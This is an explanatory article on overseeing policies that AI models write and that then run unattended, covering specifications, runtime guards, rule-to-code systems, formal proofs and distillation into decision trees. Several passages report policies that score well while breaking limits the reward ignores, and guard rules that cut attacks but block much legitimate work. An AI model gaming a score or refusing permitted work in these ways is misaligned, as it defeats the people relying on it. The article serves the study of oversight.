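# Overseeing AI systems that write policies which then run without them

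## What an authored policy is and where it can be checked

In control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), a policy is a fixed rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. For example, a simple thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees, switches it off above 21 degrees, and changes nothing in between. Engineers have long written such rules by hand or obtained them by training. Since about 2022, language models have written them too, for robots, games, data centres and, most recently, a tractor. Once a policy runs on its own, the model that wrote it takes no part in the thousands or millions of decisions that follow, so whoever approves the policy has to find out by other means whether those decisions are acceptable.

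The state is the information that reaches the policy at the moment of decision. For the thermostat, it is the temperature and whether the heating is already on. An action is the policy's output in response. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a steel-rolling controller whose state is ten numbers, including the slab's thickness and temperature. Each action sets how much to flatten the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual notation. A policy is a function π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over the actions. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, so the same state always yields the same action. Some policies take the whole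 history of states and actions as input instead of the current state alone.

The author model is the AI model that writes the policy and is absent when the policy runs. The authored policy can be program code, a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or the weights of a small neural network (the numbers that determine the network's output). The overseer is the person or body that must approve the policy and answer for it.

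### An invented trading rule

Suppose that an author model has written a rule for a firm that trades a single stock. The firm, the stock and the rule are all invented. Once a second the rule receives a signal s between −1 and 1, which is high when the stock looks attractive, and the firm's reported position, meaning the number of shares that the firm's records show it to hold. A negative position means that the firm has sold borrowed shares. The rule computes a target of 1,000 × s shares and orders the difference between the target and the reported position:

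```python
def decide(s, reported_position):
    target = 1000 * s
    order = target - reported_position
    return order    # positive: buy; negative: sell
```

At a signal of 0.4 and a reported position of 250 shares, the target is 400 and the rule orders 150 more.

### Fixed decisions and live ones

The firm could instead let a language model act live, with software that sends it the signal and the position every second and carries out whatever order comes back. Nobody could list the model's decisions beforehand, because it might answer differently to the same numbers on two occasions and its input could be any text. A laptop can print every decision the four-line rule would make. If the signal takes 2,001 values in steps of 0.001 and the position lies between −1,000 and 1,000 shares, there are 2,001 × 2,001 combinations, or about four million. This list leaves out the market that receives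 the orders. To study the market before release, the overseer needs an environment model, a description of the world that can be used to test the policy or prove things about it.

Most policies are too large to list in this way, and writing a policy as code does not by itself make it tractable. As Lin and colleagues point out, Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for settling questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. An overseer who wants complete answers therefore has reason to consider what form the policy will take before anyone writes it.

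Replacing a live model with fixed code need not reduce performance much. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model, write complete Python policies for 16 one-player text games. The policies earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2-High playing live. Running the code cost almost nothing, while the live games of GPT-5.2, with and without extended reasoning, cost about $640. The difference in reward is weak evidence that the code plays better, because GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times and did better than the code in five games and worse in three, with eight ties. Newer models have also overtaken both Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5.2-High. The results do suggest that fixed code can perform about as well as a live model on small, well-defined tasks. Lou and colleagues did not test complete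 policies on two-player games, where a good move depends on the opponent's strategy and often requires a search during play.

The main loss is that an authored policy can't answer questions and, unless its author built in a check, doesn't test whether the conditions it was written for still hold. An overseer can ask a live model why it placed an order, though the answer may not be the true reason, and a live model that reads a notice about changed trading hours can take the change into account. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) started with a neural network trained to steer a vehicle whose steering responded after a dead time of 0.2 seconds. The research tractor at the Technical University of Munich has a dead time of 0.45 seconds and responds more slowly after that, and a policy learned for one delay does not carry over to another. The network's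 only output is a steering command every 0.05 seconds, so it can't signal that the machine has changed.

### Ways of writing a policy

The quickest way to get a policy from a language model is to ask for it once. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a list of the functions available on a robot, a few examples of instructions with matching code, and a new instruction written as a code comment. The model then wrote a program, such as a loop that moves a red block five centimetres at a time while it is to the left of a blue bowl. Before running a program, the system scanned it for a few forbidden constructs, such as import statements. In simulated tabletop tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials on multi-step tasks and 62% on tasks that needed spatial reasoning. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they could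 not tell in advance whether a program was correct. Some of the programs were also not authored policies in the strict sense, because they called a language model again while running to work out which object a phrase referred to.

Most current methods alternate between proposing a policy and simulating it, so that the model can use the failures of one draft to improve the next. In Lou and colleagues' system, a draft that makes an illegal move scores 0 and any other draft scores 0.5 plus half its reward in the game. The system picks a promising or little-tried draft, shows the model where it went wrong and asks for a better one. Reaching a finished policy took about 89 such rounds on average. The model can also work with less information. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) describes a method that supplies the states, actions and reward as Python code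 but withholds how the environment responds to actions. In prompted policy search, which *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (2026) extends, the model sees earlier lists of numerical parameters with the reward each one earned, and proposes a new list instead of writing code. All of these methods select drafts by score, so a requirement left out of the score affects the result only if the model happens to respect it unasked.

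Since November 2026, language models have also been used to write a neural network's weights directly as text, with no training. Researchers at MIT introduced this method as weight-space programming. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated their experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Starting from all-zero weights and without any feedback, the model wrote policies that beat conventionally trained ones on four of five control and game tasks, though the trained networks were a weak baseline, with only 100,000 steps of practice. Every network the model wrote implemented a known textbook controller, which is more informative for an overseer. Oksanen allowed two models 25 simulated evaluations each, and they produced working 253-weight controllers from zero and repaired the mismatched network described above. All of these networks steered the real tractor without human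 intervention, with errors about the same size as those of pure pursuit, a classic steering method. The controllers written from zero were sparse and had a structure that control engineers would recognise. This is encouraging for anyone who has to read such a network, but the evidence comes from one session per model and starting network.

Distillation takes a policy that works but is too complex to check and trains a simpler one, such as a decision tree, to imitate it.

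### From program synthesis to Google's data centres

Long before language models, researchers in program synthesis were trying to construct programs automatically from a description of what they should do. One branch of this work, genetic programming, keeps a pool of candidate programs, changes and recombines them at random, and retains the ones that score well. Its main weakness was that people had to design the rules for making changes by hand. Language models trained on code removed this limitation because they can propose changes that make sense to a programmer. *Code as Policies* applied such a model to robots in 2022. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch combined a model with the evolutionary method to write single functions of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), rewrites whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs thousands of model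 calls where FunSearch needed millions. By 2026, a survey of the field, *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), treated programs that act as policies as an established line of work.

AlphaEvolve also supplied one of the best-documented authored policies in everyday use. Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to avoid stranding resources: a machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs, however many of its processors stand idle. The policy gives each candidate machine a score. Let c be the processor capacity that the job requires divided by the capacity the machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The score is

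−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The sum c + m is small when the machine has plenty of room. The remaining two terms add up to 2, their lowest possible value, when the job would take equal shares of the free processors and the free memory, and they grow as the shares drift apart. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5, and one with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.875, so the job goes to the better-balanced machine. Anyone can repeat this arithmetic on paper for any job. According to Novikov and colleagues, that kind of transparency was one reason why Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning here, along with better performance.

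The engineers had AlphaEvolve start from the existing scoring rule and graded its proposals in a simulator, using historical snapshots of Google's workloads. They tested the winner on recent workloads not used in the search, then released it to the entire fleet. Measurements after the release matched the simulator's results: the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, and undated Google Cloud material for customers describes the recovery as continuing. Google's more recent announcements give no new figure for the scheduling rule. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) instead describes other policies. It calls the system a core part of the company's infrastructure and credits it with better rules for what to keep in fast memory, and with rules for reorganising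 stored data in the Spanner database that cut redundant writing by 20%. In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes several early users, including an engineering director at the software company JetBrains, who stresses that his engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

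### Where oversight can attach

Those responsibilities fall at different moments in the life of a policy, and an overseer can intervene in five places. One is the specification, which states precisely what the policy must and must not do. Another is the moment of each decision, when a separate component called a runtime guard inspects every action before it takes effect and can block or replace it. The table shows what an overseer can learn at each place, with Google's scheduling rule as the example.

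| Point of oversight | What the overseer can know there | Google's scheduling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Author model | How well the model's earlier policies turned out, and what instructions and feedback it received for this one | An early version of AlphaEvolve wrote the rule, starting from the one in production |
| Specification | Whether the stated requirements are clear, consistent and what people actually want, before any policy exists | Engineers chose the score and the workloads in the simulator |
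| Finished policy | What the policy does in any state the overseer tries and, with a proof, in every state that the proof's assumptions cover | The formula fits on one line, and engineers tested it on unseen workloads |
| Each decision at runtime | The actual state and the proposed action, though not yet the consequences | Borg lets the rule rank only machines that it has already found able to run the job |
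| Results afterwards | What really happened, including under conditions that nobody had modelled, but too late to prevent it | Measurements across the fleet showed the 0.7% recovery |

Mistakes do less harm in Google's case, largely because of the restriction in the fourth row. A bad scoring formula could waste capacity, but it could not place a job on a machine unable to run it, so the engineers could wait for the results to learn part of what they needed to know. The invented trading rule has no such restriction. It sends an order straight to the market every second, and correcting the code does not recover money lost on a bad order.

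## Stating what the policy must do, and checking that statement

The owner of the invented trading firm might ask for a rule that follows the signal without taking silly risks. An overseer can't test a policy against that request, because two sensible people could disagree about whether an order took a silly risk. A specification replaces the request with requirements that a policy either meets or breaks.

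### Kinds of requirement

The simplest kind of requirement limits a single action. Another limits the combined effect of many actions, since a hundred small orders can do as much harm as one enormous one. Both are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A progress property requires that something good eventually happens, such as finishing the job. Other requirements concern how the policy responds to its inputs. For example, Siboni and colleagues required that their steel-rolling controllers never roll faster when the rolling force rises. Where chance plays a part, the overseer may have to settle for a minimum probability, such as a 0.99 probability that a robot reaches its goal without a collision.

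The trading rule could have one requirement of each kind:

| Kind of requirement | For the trading rule |
|---|---|
| Limit on a single action | No order exceeds 500 shares in either direction |
| Limit on cumulative effect | The firm's actual position never goes beyond 1,000 shares in either direction |
| Progress | If the signal stays constant, the actual position reaches the target within five seconds |
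| Sensible response | At the same reported position, a higher signal never leads the rule to buy less or sell more |
| Probability bound | With probability at least 0.99, the firm loses no more than $5,000 in a trading day |

With no shares and a signal of 0.6, the four-line rule orders 600, which breaks the order limit. It meets the response requirement in every state, because the order, 1,000 × s minus the reported position, can only rise as s rises. The remaining requirements depend on things outside the code, such as how fast the market fills orders, how fast the firm's records catch up and how the stock price moves, so the overseer has to write down assumptions about these as well.

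A policy that never places an order would satisfy the order limit, the response requirement and, if the firm starts with few shares, the position limit. Only the progress requirement rules it out. Siboni and colleagues found that their best controller passed every safety check but stalled on some jobs, because none of their 11 formal requirements concerned progress. The response requirement has a similar loophole, since a controller that always rolls at the same speed satisfies it by never rolling faster when the force rises. They therefore checked separately whether the speed responded at all, and found that 53% of their 174 controllers never changed it with force or temperature on the test inputs. The probability bound is the loosest of the five requirements, because it allows a loss above $5,000 on two or three days a year and does not limit the size of the loss on those days.

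### Why a score is not a specification

Most methods of writing a policy select drafts by score, but a score doesn't fully specify what the policy must do. In the steel-rolling results, the best controller earned an average reward of 60.9 on 81 test scenarios, against 46.7 for a simple hand-written one, and cut the average temperature error from 38.8 degrees to 7.7. It also exceeded the equipment's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written controller. The reward subtracts points for exceeding a limit but doesn't forbid it, so a controller can break the limits and still score higher overall. The formal requirements didn't prevent this because they covered the controller's actions and not the resulting force and torque.

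The same thing can happen in the trading firm. Suppose that the score is the expected profit in dollars, minus $1 for every share above the 500-share limit. An order for 600 shares costs $100 in penalties. If the extra 100 shares bring in $150, the search will prefer the oversized order. A penalty of $2 a share would reverse that choice, until a stronger signal made the extra shares worth $250. In symbols, the search maximises

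E[profit − λ × excess]

where E stands for the average over the test scenarios, and λ is in effect the price of breaking the limit. A specification instead requires that the excess be zero in every state, whatever the profit. Averaging adds a further problem, because one severe breach in a thousand scenarios barely changes the mean.

A score is still useful for choosing among policies that meet the specification, much as Google's scheduling formula ranks only machines that can run the job.

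### Who writes the specification

Requirements are often missing or vague. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. Of these, 61% stated no rules for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. By contrast, an airline's rule that the agent can't help once a customer has flown part of the trip is checkable, because booking records show whether this has happened. All the benchmarks with checkable rules concerned agents with a narrow job. This is mildly encouraging for authored policies, which usually have a narrow job too.

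Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for three such agents in detail. Ordinary software could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as validating the details of a request. The figures depend partly on rules the researchers supplied, because one benchmark, for agents that handle medical records, had no rulebook. They had GPT-5.2 draft one, then used a hazard analysis to expand it to 88 rules.

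In a trading firm, the risk manager knows why the limit should be 500 shares, and a programmer knows how to express it. A model can now do much of the programmer's work, but it can't replace the risk manager's knowledge. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists nowhere else. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and others 1, 3, 4, and analyzing the request can't show which the user meant. An overseer can therefore have a model draft the specification, but someone who knows what the firm wants has to confirm it.

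### Systems that turn written rules into code

Four recent systems, built to control live agents, use a model to translate rules from ordinary language into executable form. Each system produces a rule that takes a proposed action and some facts about the situation, then allows or refuses the action. Such a rule is itself an authored policy, so it needs its own specification and approval.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a safety request and a description of the agent. A model writes a Python function that enforces the request and, separately, a list of formal constraints on that function. The system then looks for ambiguities and puts questions to the user. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading and records it as an assumption. Next it generates tests and revises the function until it passes. Finally Nagini, a program verifier for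 Python, tries to prove a statement of the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. A failed proof goes back to the model as feedback.

A successful proof shows that the function meets the constraints, but not that the constraints match the request. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to confirm this match by hand. The risk of a mismatch is considerable because the model derives both the function and the constraints from the same request. If the model misreads the request, the same error can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed.

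In tests on access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no errors. On rules for web tasks, it caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, but between 5% and 9% of its refusals were mistaken. In a security benchmark, it reduced the success rate of attacks on agents to zero. But when Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof step, so that benchmark can't show how much the proof contributes.

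*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates rulebooks into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules. Cedar's tools then check the syntax, confirm that the rules refer only to things that exist in the system, and look for contradictions and rules with no effect. These checks are exact but cover only the form of the rules. Another model judges whether the rules mean the same as the rulebook, and a person still has to audit that judgement.

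The comments in the published rules show why. The rulebook limited the agent to retrieving the records it needed, but the Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50, a limit that isn't in the rulebook. An earlier version banned all urgent orders, although the rulebook allowed them when the user asked for them. The published set also omits several requirements that Cedar can't express, such as not filling in details the user never gave.

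Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 88 medical rules, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. They report that the Cedar rules cover more of the rulebook than the hand-coded ones, but don't say how many of the 88. As evidence, they count the recorded agent runs that the Cedar rules would have blocked, including 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. This may well reflect broad coverage, because the rulebook required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, but overly strict rules could produce the same result. The recorded agents also couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so the figure measures neither the share of the rulebook covered nor the rate of mistaken refusals.

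*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what a person must check. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. For each rule, a model writes a formal statement, a function that tests whether an action complies, and a proof that the function returns "true" exactly when the statement holds. One rule, for example, requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. The system accepts the function only if the proof succeeds, so a person needs to compare only the formal statement with the original sentence. Someone did this for all 20 rules in a telecom company's rulebook and found no mismatches. Generating the checks cost about $2.

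With the Lean checks, a small model scored 83.77% on the telecom tasks, compared with 32.17% unaided and 87.70% with Python checks that people had validated. These scores measure the agent's success at its tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about errors in the checks. A more serious problem was that the rulebook allowed customers to add at most 2 gigabytes of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2. Neither a proof nor a faithful comparison of the sentence with its translation could reveal this mismatch. Bhat and colleagues found such gaps by studying the agent's behaviour on ten practice tasks. Checks based on the written rulebook alone had raised the score to 42.11%, and adding the missing requirements produced a larger gain, to 71.10%.

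Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, reduce each situation to a record with a fixed set of fields, each with a small number of possible values. One field, for example, gives the origin of a piece of information, which may be the user or an untrusted web page. A model proposes rules over these records after seeing the tool descriptions, some legitimate tasks and some attacks. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for a record r and a decision v such that

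Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Z3 searches for a possible record r for which the rules P produce a decision v that violates a safety requirement A. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the rules. If none exists, the requirement holds for every possible record. People still have to choose the safety requirements and confirm the rules. The proof also assumes that each record describes the real situation correctly, and a language model fills in some of the fields at runtime.

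In the main tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on the harder benchmark, the completion rate without any attack fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. With rules developed on a different benchmark, it fell to 10.0%, although no attack succeeded. Z3 checked only safety requirements, which a set of rules can satisfy by refusing nearly everything. Checking that the rules also allowed useful work would have needed a separate progress requirement.

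### Whether this only moves the trust

Checking a policy against a specification still requires trust, but in the specification rather than the code, so a proof that a policy meets the wrong requirements is of little use. The usual defence is that a specification is easier to check than a policy, and this has some merit.

The most obvious reason is that a specification can be much shorter than the policy. A 500-share limit takes one line whether the policy has four lines or four thousand. The advantage is largest when the specification covers only the few things that matter most. It disappears for very small policies. The five requirements for the trading rule, for example, are longer than the rule itself. It also shrinks when the specification is meant to cover everything. The Cedar rules for medical records run to hundreds of lines and rely on further code to work out, for example, whether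 the user asked for an urgent order.

It also helps to have different people or models write the specification and the policy, because they are less likely to make the same mistake than one model that writes both. They may still repeat an error from a shared source, as independent translators would have done with the telecom company's "at most 2 gigabytes".

Examples can expose errors that are hard to see in a formula. Lahiri recommends testing that a specification accepts outputs known to be correct and rejects those same outputs after they have been altered. He describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated this specification as strong, but automated tests showed that an empty list always satisfies it. For the trading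 rule, an overseer could start with the correct order of 150 shares at a signal of 0.4 and a position of 250. Changing the order to 650 violates the order limit. Changing it to 0 every time violates only the progress requirement, so that error would go undetected if the requirement were deleted.

Examples also make it easier for people to say what they want. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, finds inputs for which several candidate programs give different outputs, then has the user judge whether a proposed output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and users can only judge the cases the system presents.

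A solver can also search for contradictions before anyone writes a policy. Suppose the progress requirement allowed two seconds instead of five. Moving from −1,000 shares to 1,000 takes at least four orders of 500, and the rule places one order a second, so no policy could meet both requirements. This kind of search is thorough and takes little compute, but it finds only conflicts between requirements, not requirements that are missing or refer to the wrong thing.

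Suppose the overseer had limited the reported position, rather than the actual one, to 1,000 shares. That requirement is just as short, contradicts nothing and passes every example in which the two numbers agree. If the firm's records then freeze at 250 shares while the signal stays at 0.4, the rule buys 150 shares every second, and after six seconds the firm holds 1,150. The policy still complies because the reported position is 250. Comparing the formula with the sentence it came from would not reveal the mistake, but someone who knows how the firm updates its records might spot it.

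## Distilling a learned policy into a form that can be checked

The trading rule fits in four lines, but many of the best-performing policies are large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Even with a precise specification, an overseer may be unable to check whether such a network meets it. Distillation avoids this problem by training a simpler policy, the student, to imitate the network, which serves as the teacher. The overseer then checks and releases the student.

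### Why the form of a policy matters

A computer can check a decision tree thoroughly because the tree divides the possible states into boxes. Each path through the tree is a series of comparisons, such as whether the signal is above 0.3 and whether the position is below 500 shares, and ends at a leaf that specifies one action. To check whether a tree with 1,000 leaves ever orders more than 500 shares, the computer only has to look at 1,000 actions.

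Networks are harder to check. In the most common kind, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input, and the network computes a different formula for each pattern of active units. Sixteen units allow at most 65,536 patterns, while 1,800 units allow up to 2^1800. Verification programs can rule out most patterns without examining them, but Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the computation required still rises steeply with size, even among small networks.

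In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tested how far the inputs to a decision tree and a neural network, both trained to play the video game Pong, could shift before the policy changed its action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For the network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved since then, but networks have also grown larger.

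Programs can be easier or harder to check than either, depending on the language they are written in. If the language allows arbitrary code, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for every program. If it has no open-ended loops, a checker can go through each program branch by branch.

| Form | What a computer can check | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
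| Large network | Usually only sampled inputs and small regions around them | Almost nothing |
| Small network, with up to a few hundred weights | Often every input in a stated range | The arithmetic, and sometimes the overall pattern |
| Decision tree | Every leaf, even when there are thousands | Any single decision, but the whole tree only if it is small |
| Program | Nearly everything in a restricted language, with no general method for arbitrary code | Depends on its length and how clearly it is written |

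How readable a policy is depends on more than its form. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following one decision and reading the entire policy. A single decision is easy to follow in a tree because it uses only one path, but a compact network can be shorter to read in full than a deep tree. They measured running time and file size rather than asking people, so their results concern how much work reading a policy takes, not how well a reader would understand it.

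### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, is the usual starting point for distilling a network into a tree. It needs a simulator and two quantities. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the teacher throughout. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning to serve as the teacher.
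2. Run a policy in the simulator and collect the states it reaches. Use the teacher in the first round and the latest student in every later round.
3. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would take, and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Give each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions. This is the reward that the worst possible action would forfeit.
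5. Draw a sample from the data in proportion to the weights, and fit a decision tree to it with a standard algorithm.
6. Go back to step 2 for a set number of rounds (80 for Pong), then keep the student that does best in fresh trials.

Letting the student act matters because a small mistake can lead to states that the teacher would never have reached. A student that has seen only the teacher's runs has no examples for those states, so one mistake tends to lead to another. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard bound for this kind of copying. If the student errs in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, its performance loss relative to the teacher over T steps can reach T²ε, because an early error can spoil every later step.

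Two invented states show what the weights do. Suppose the trading firm has trained a large network that either buys or sells 100 shares at a time. In the quiet state, the firm holds few shares and the price is steady. In the dangerous state, the firm already holds 950 shares and the price has started to fall.

| | Quiet state | Dangerous state |
|---|---|---|
| Times it occurs in the data | 99 | 1 |
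| Teacher's action | Buy | Sell |
| V(s), expected profit with the teacher's action | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Lowest Q(s, a), expected profit with the wrong action | $9.80 | −$40.00 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 50 |
| Weight × occurrences | 19.8 | 50 |

Suppose both states fall into the same leaf, so the tree has to take the same action in both. Without weights, the fitting algorithm selects buying, because it matches the teacher 99 times out of 100. Under VIPER, the dangerous state makes up about 72% of the new sample (50 out of 69.8), so the algorithm selects selling. Selling matches the teacher only once in 100 decisions, but it costs $19.80 over those decisions, compared with $50 for buying. A tree with room for another leaf could get both states right, and the weights make the algorithm much more likely to use its next comparison to separate them.

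The weight reflects only the worst action. If the policy could also hold its position, and holding in the dangerous state cost just $1, VIPER would still treat a mistaken hold as seriously as a mistaken purchase. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, instead penalizes each wrong action by its own estimated loss of reward. Both methods calculate these losses from the teacher's estimates of reward, so neither gives extra weight to breaking a limit that the reward ignores.

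### What Bastani and colleagues proved

For Atari Pong, the inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (comparisons and leaves together) that played perfectly in tests. Without the weights, a perfect tree needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the game moves, so they couldn't prove that the tree would keep winning. They could only establish, for five randomly chosen states, how much the inputs could shift without changing the action.

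They proved more about a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent. A 31-node tree played this game perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. Adding one comparison at the top of the tree fixed this, as did slightly lengthening the paddle. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses if the ball's speed stays within a stated range.

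In the cart-pole task, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A decision tree with one comparison did this for all 200 steps of a test run, but the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified version of the physics. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, and Bastani and colleagues did not prove any properties of that tree.

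### Short programs and slanted boundaries

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled networks into short programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first writes a sketch, a template that limits what the program may contain. Their sketch allowed programs to switch between PID controllers, a standard type that responds to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. A search then proposed programs within the sketch and tuned their numbers to match the network's actions, including in states that only the program had reached. When they left out either the sketch or those extra states, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

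The resulting acceleration program has a single if-then-else and reads two of the car's 29 sensors. Its laps were slower than the network's, at about 62 seconds against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one, but Verma and colleagues could prove properties of the program. They proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, though they acknowledge that this is not very useful because the simulator limits the command to a preset range anyway. They also proved a limit on how sharply the command can change while the engine speed is nearly constant, from which an overseer can learn more about how the car will behave.

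The programs also completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed, and for years researchers cited this as evidence that programs generalise better. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They retrained networks with a reward that gave less credit for speed. Only 17 of 45 learned to complete their training track, but on each unfamiliar track, at least 69% of those 17 also completed laps. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a policy will cope with new conditions just because it is a program.

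Trees have a different weakness. Each comparison tests one input, so a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps. The four-line trading rule has such a boundary, because it buys whenever 1,000 × s exceeds the reported position. A tree would need at least 4,001 leaves to reproduce just the choice between buying and not buying in all four million states, while a program can do it with one subtraction.

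Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, addressed this by combining several small trees with a linear formula that decides which tree to use. On a grid with a diagonal boundary, their policy needed 3 nodes at every size, while VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. On cart-pole it matched the teacher's action more than 99% of the time, against 97% for VIPER, and reduced to a single comparison. The policy pushes the cart to the right whenever

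2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω

is greater than −1, and to the left otherwise. Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. Checking the same ten-step property took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

Better inputs can also remove the staircase. If the trading firm supplied the difference between target and reported position as an input, a tree would need only one comparison. The code that computes the new input then becomes part of the policy, and the overseer has to check it too.

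### What has improved since

The longest proofs now cover far more than ten steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees by calculating every state that the policy could reach, one step at a time. When it finds a possible failure, it traces the failure back to earlier states and starts half of the next training runs there. For cart-pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In the mountain-car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, it repaired the policy in 53 of 60 runs. Each repaired policy provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, which is a progress property. *VESPA* starts from trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, so its results also show that a checkable policy doesn't always need a teacher.

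Farooq and Iqbal (2026) also checked larger systems in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They took the networks controlling five to seven simulated drones, which exchange messages while searching a grid for targets, and distilled them into decision trees. Trees trained on the raw observations matched the networks' actions 78.2% of the time, and adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised this to 97.9%. A model checker, which calculates the probability of reaching particular states, then tested 18 requirements on the five-drone system in 52 minutes. The system met 16, including all five on safety. The two it failed concerned finding every target in time and dividing up the work.

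Performance has improved less evenly. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited their trees to 1,024 leaves and compared them with their teachers on ten tasks. On most of the simpler tasks, the scores were close. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and its teacher scored 3,917. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 and its teacher scored 8,898. VIPER's half-cheetah tree had almost five times as many nodes but scored lower than Ringer and Tokic's. The two trees had different teachers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trees have improved while falling further behind the best networks.

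Kohler and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared about 40,000 distilled policies. Small networks did well on classic control tasks and trees did well on Atari games, but no form was best everywhere. None of the distilled policies solved the game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers. Distilling a policy into a checkable form therefore seems to sacrifice little performance when the policy has few inputs, but can sacrifice too much when it has many. The trading rule has only two inputs, so it is a favourable case.

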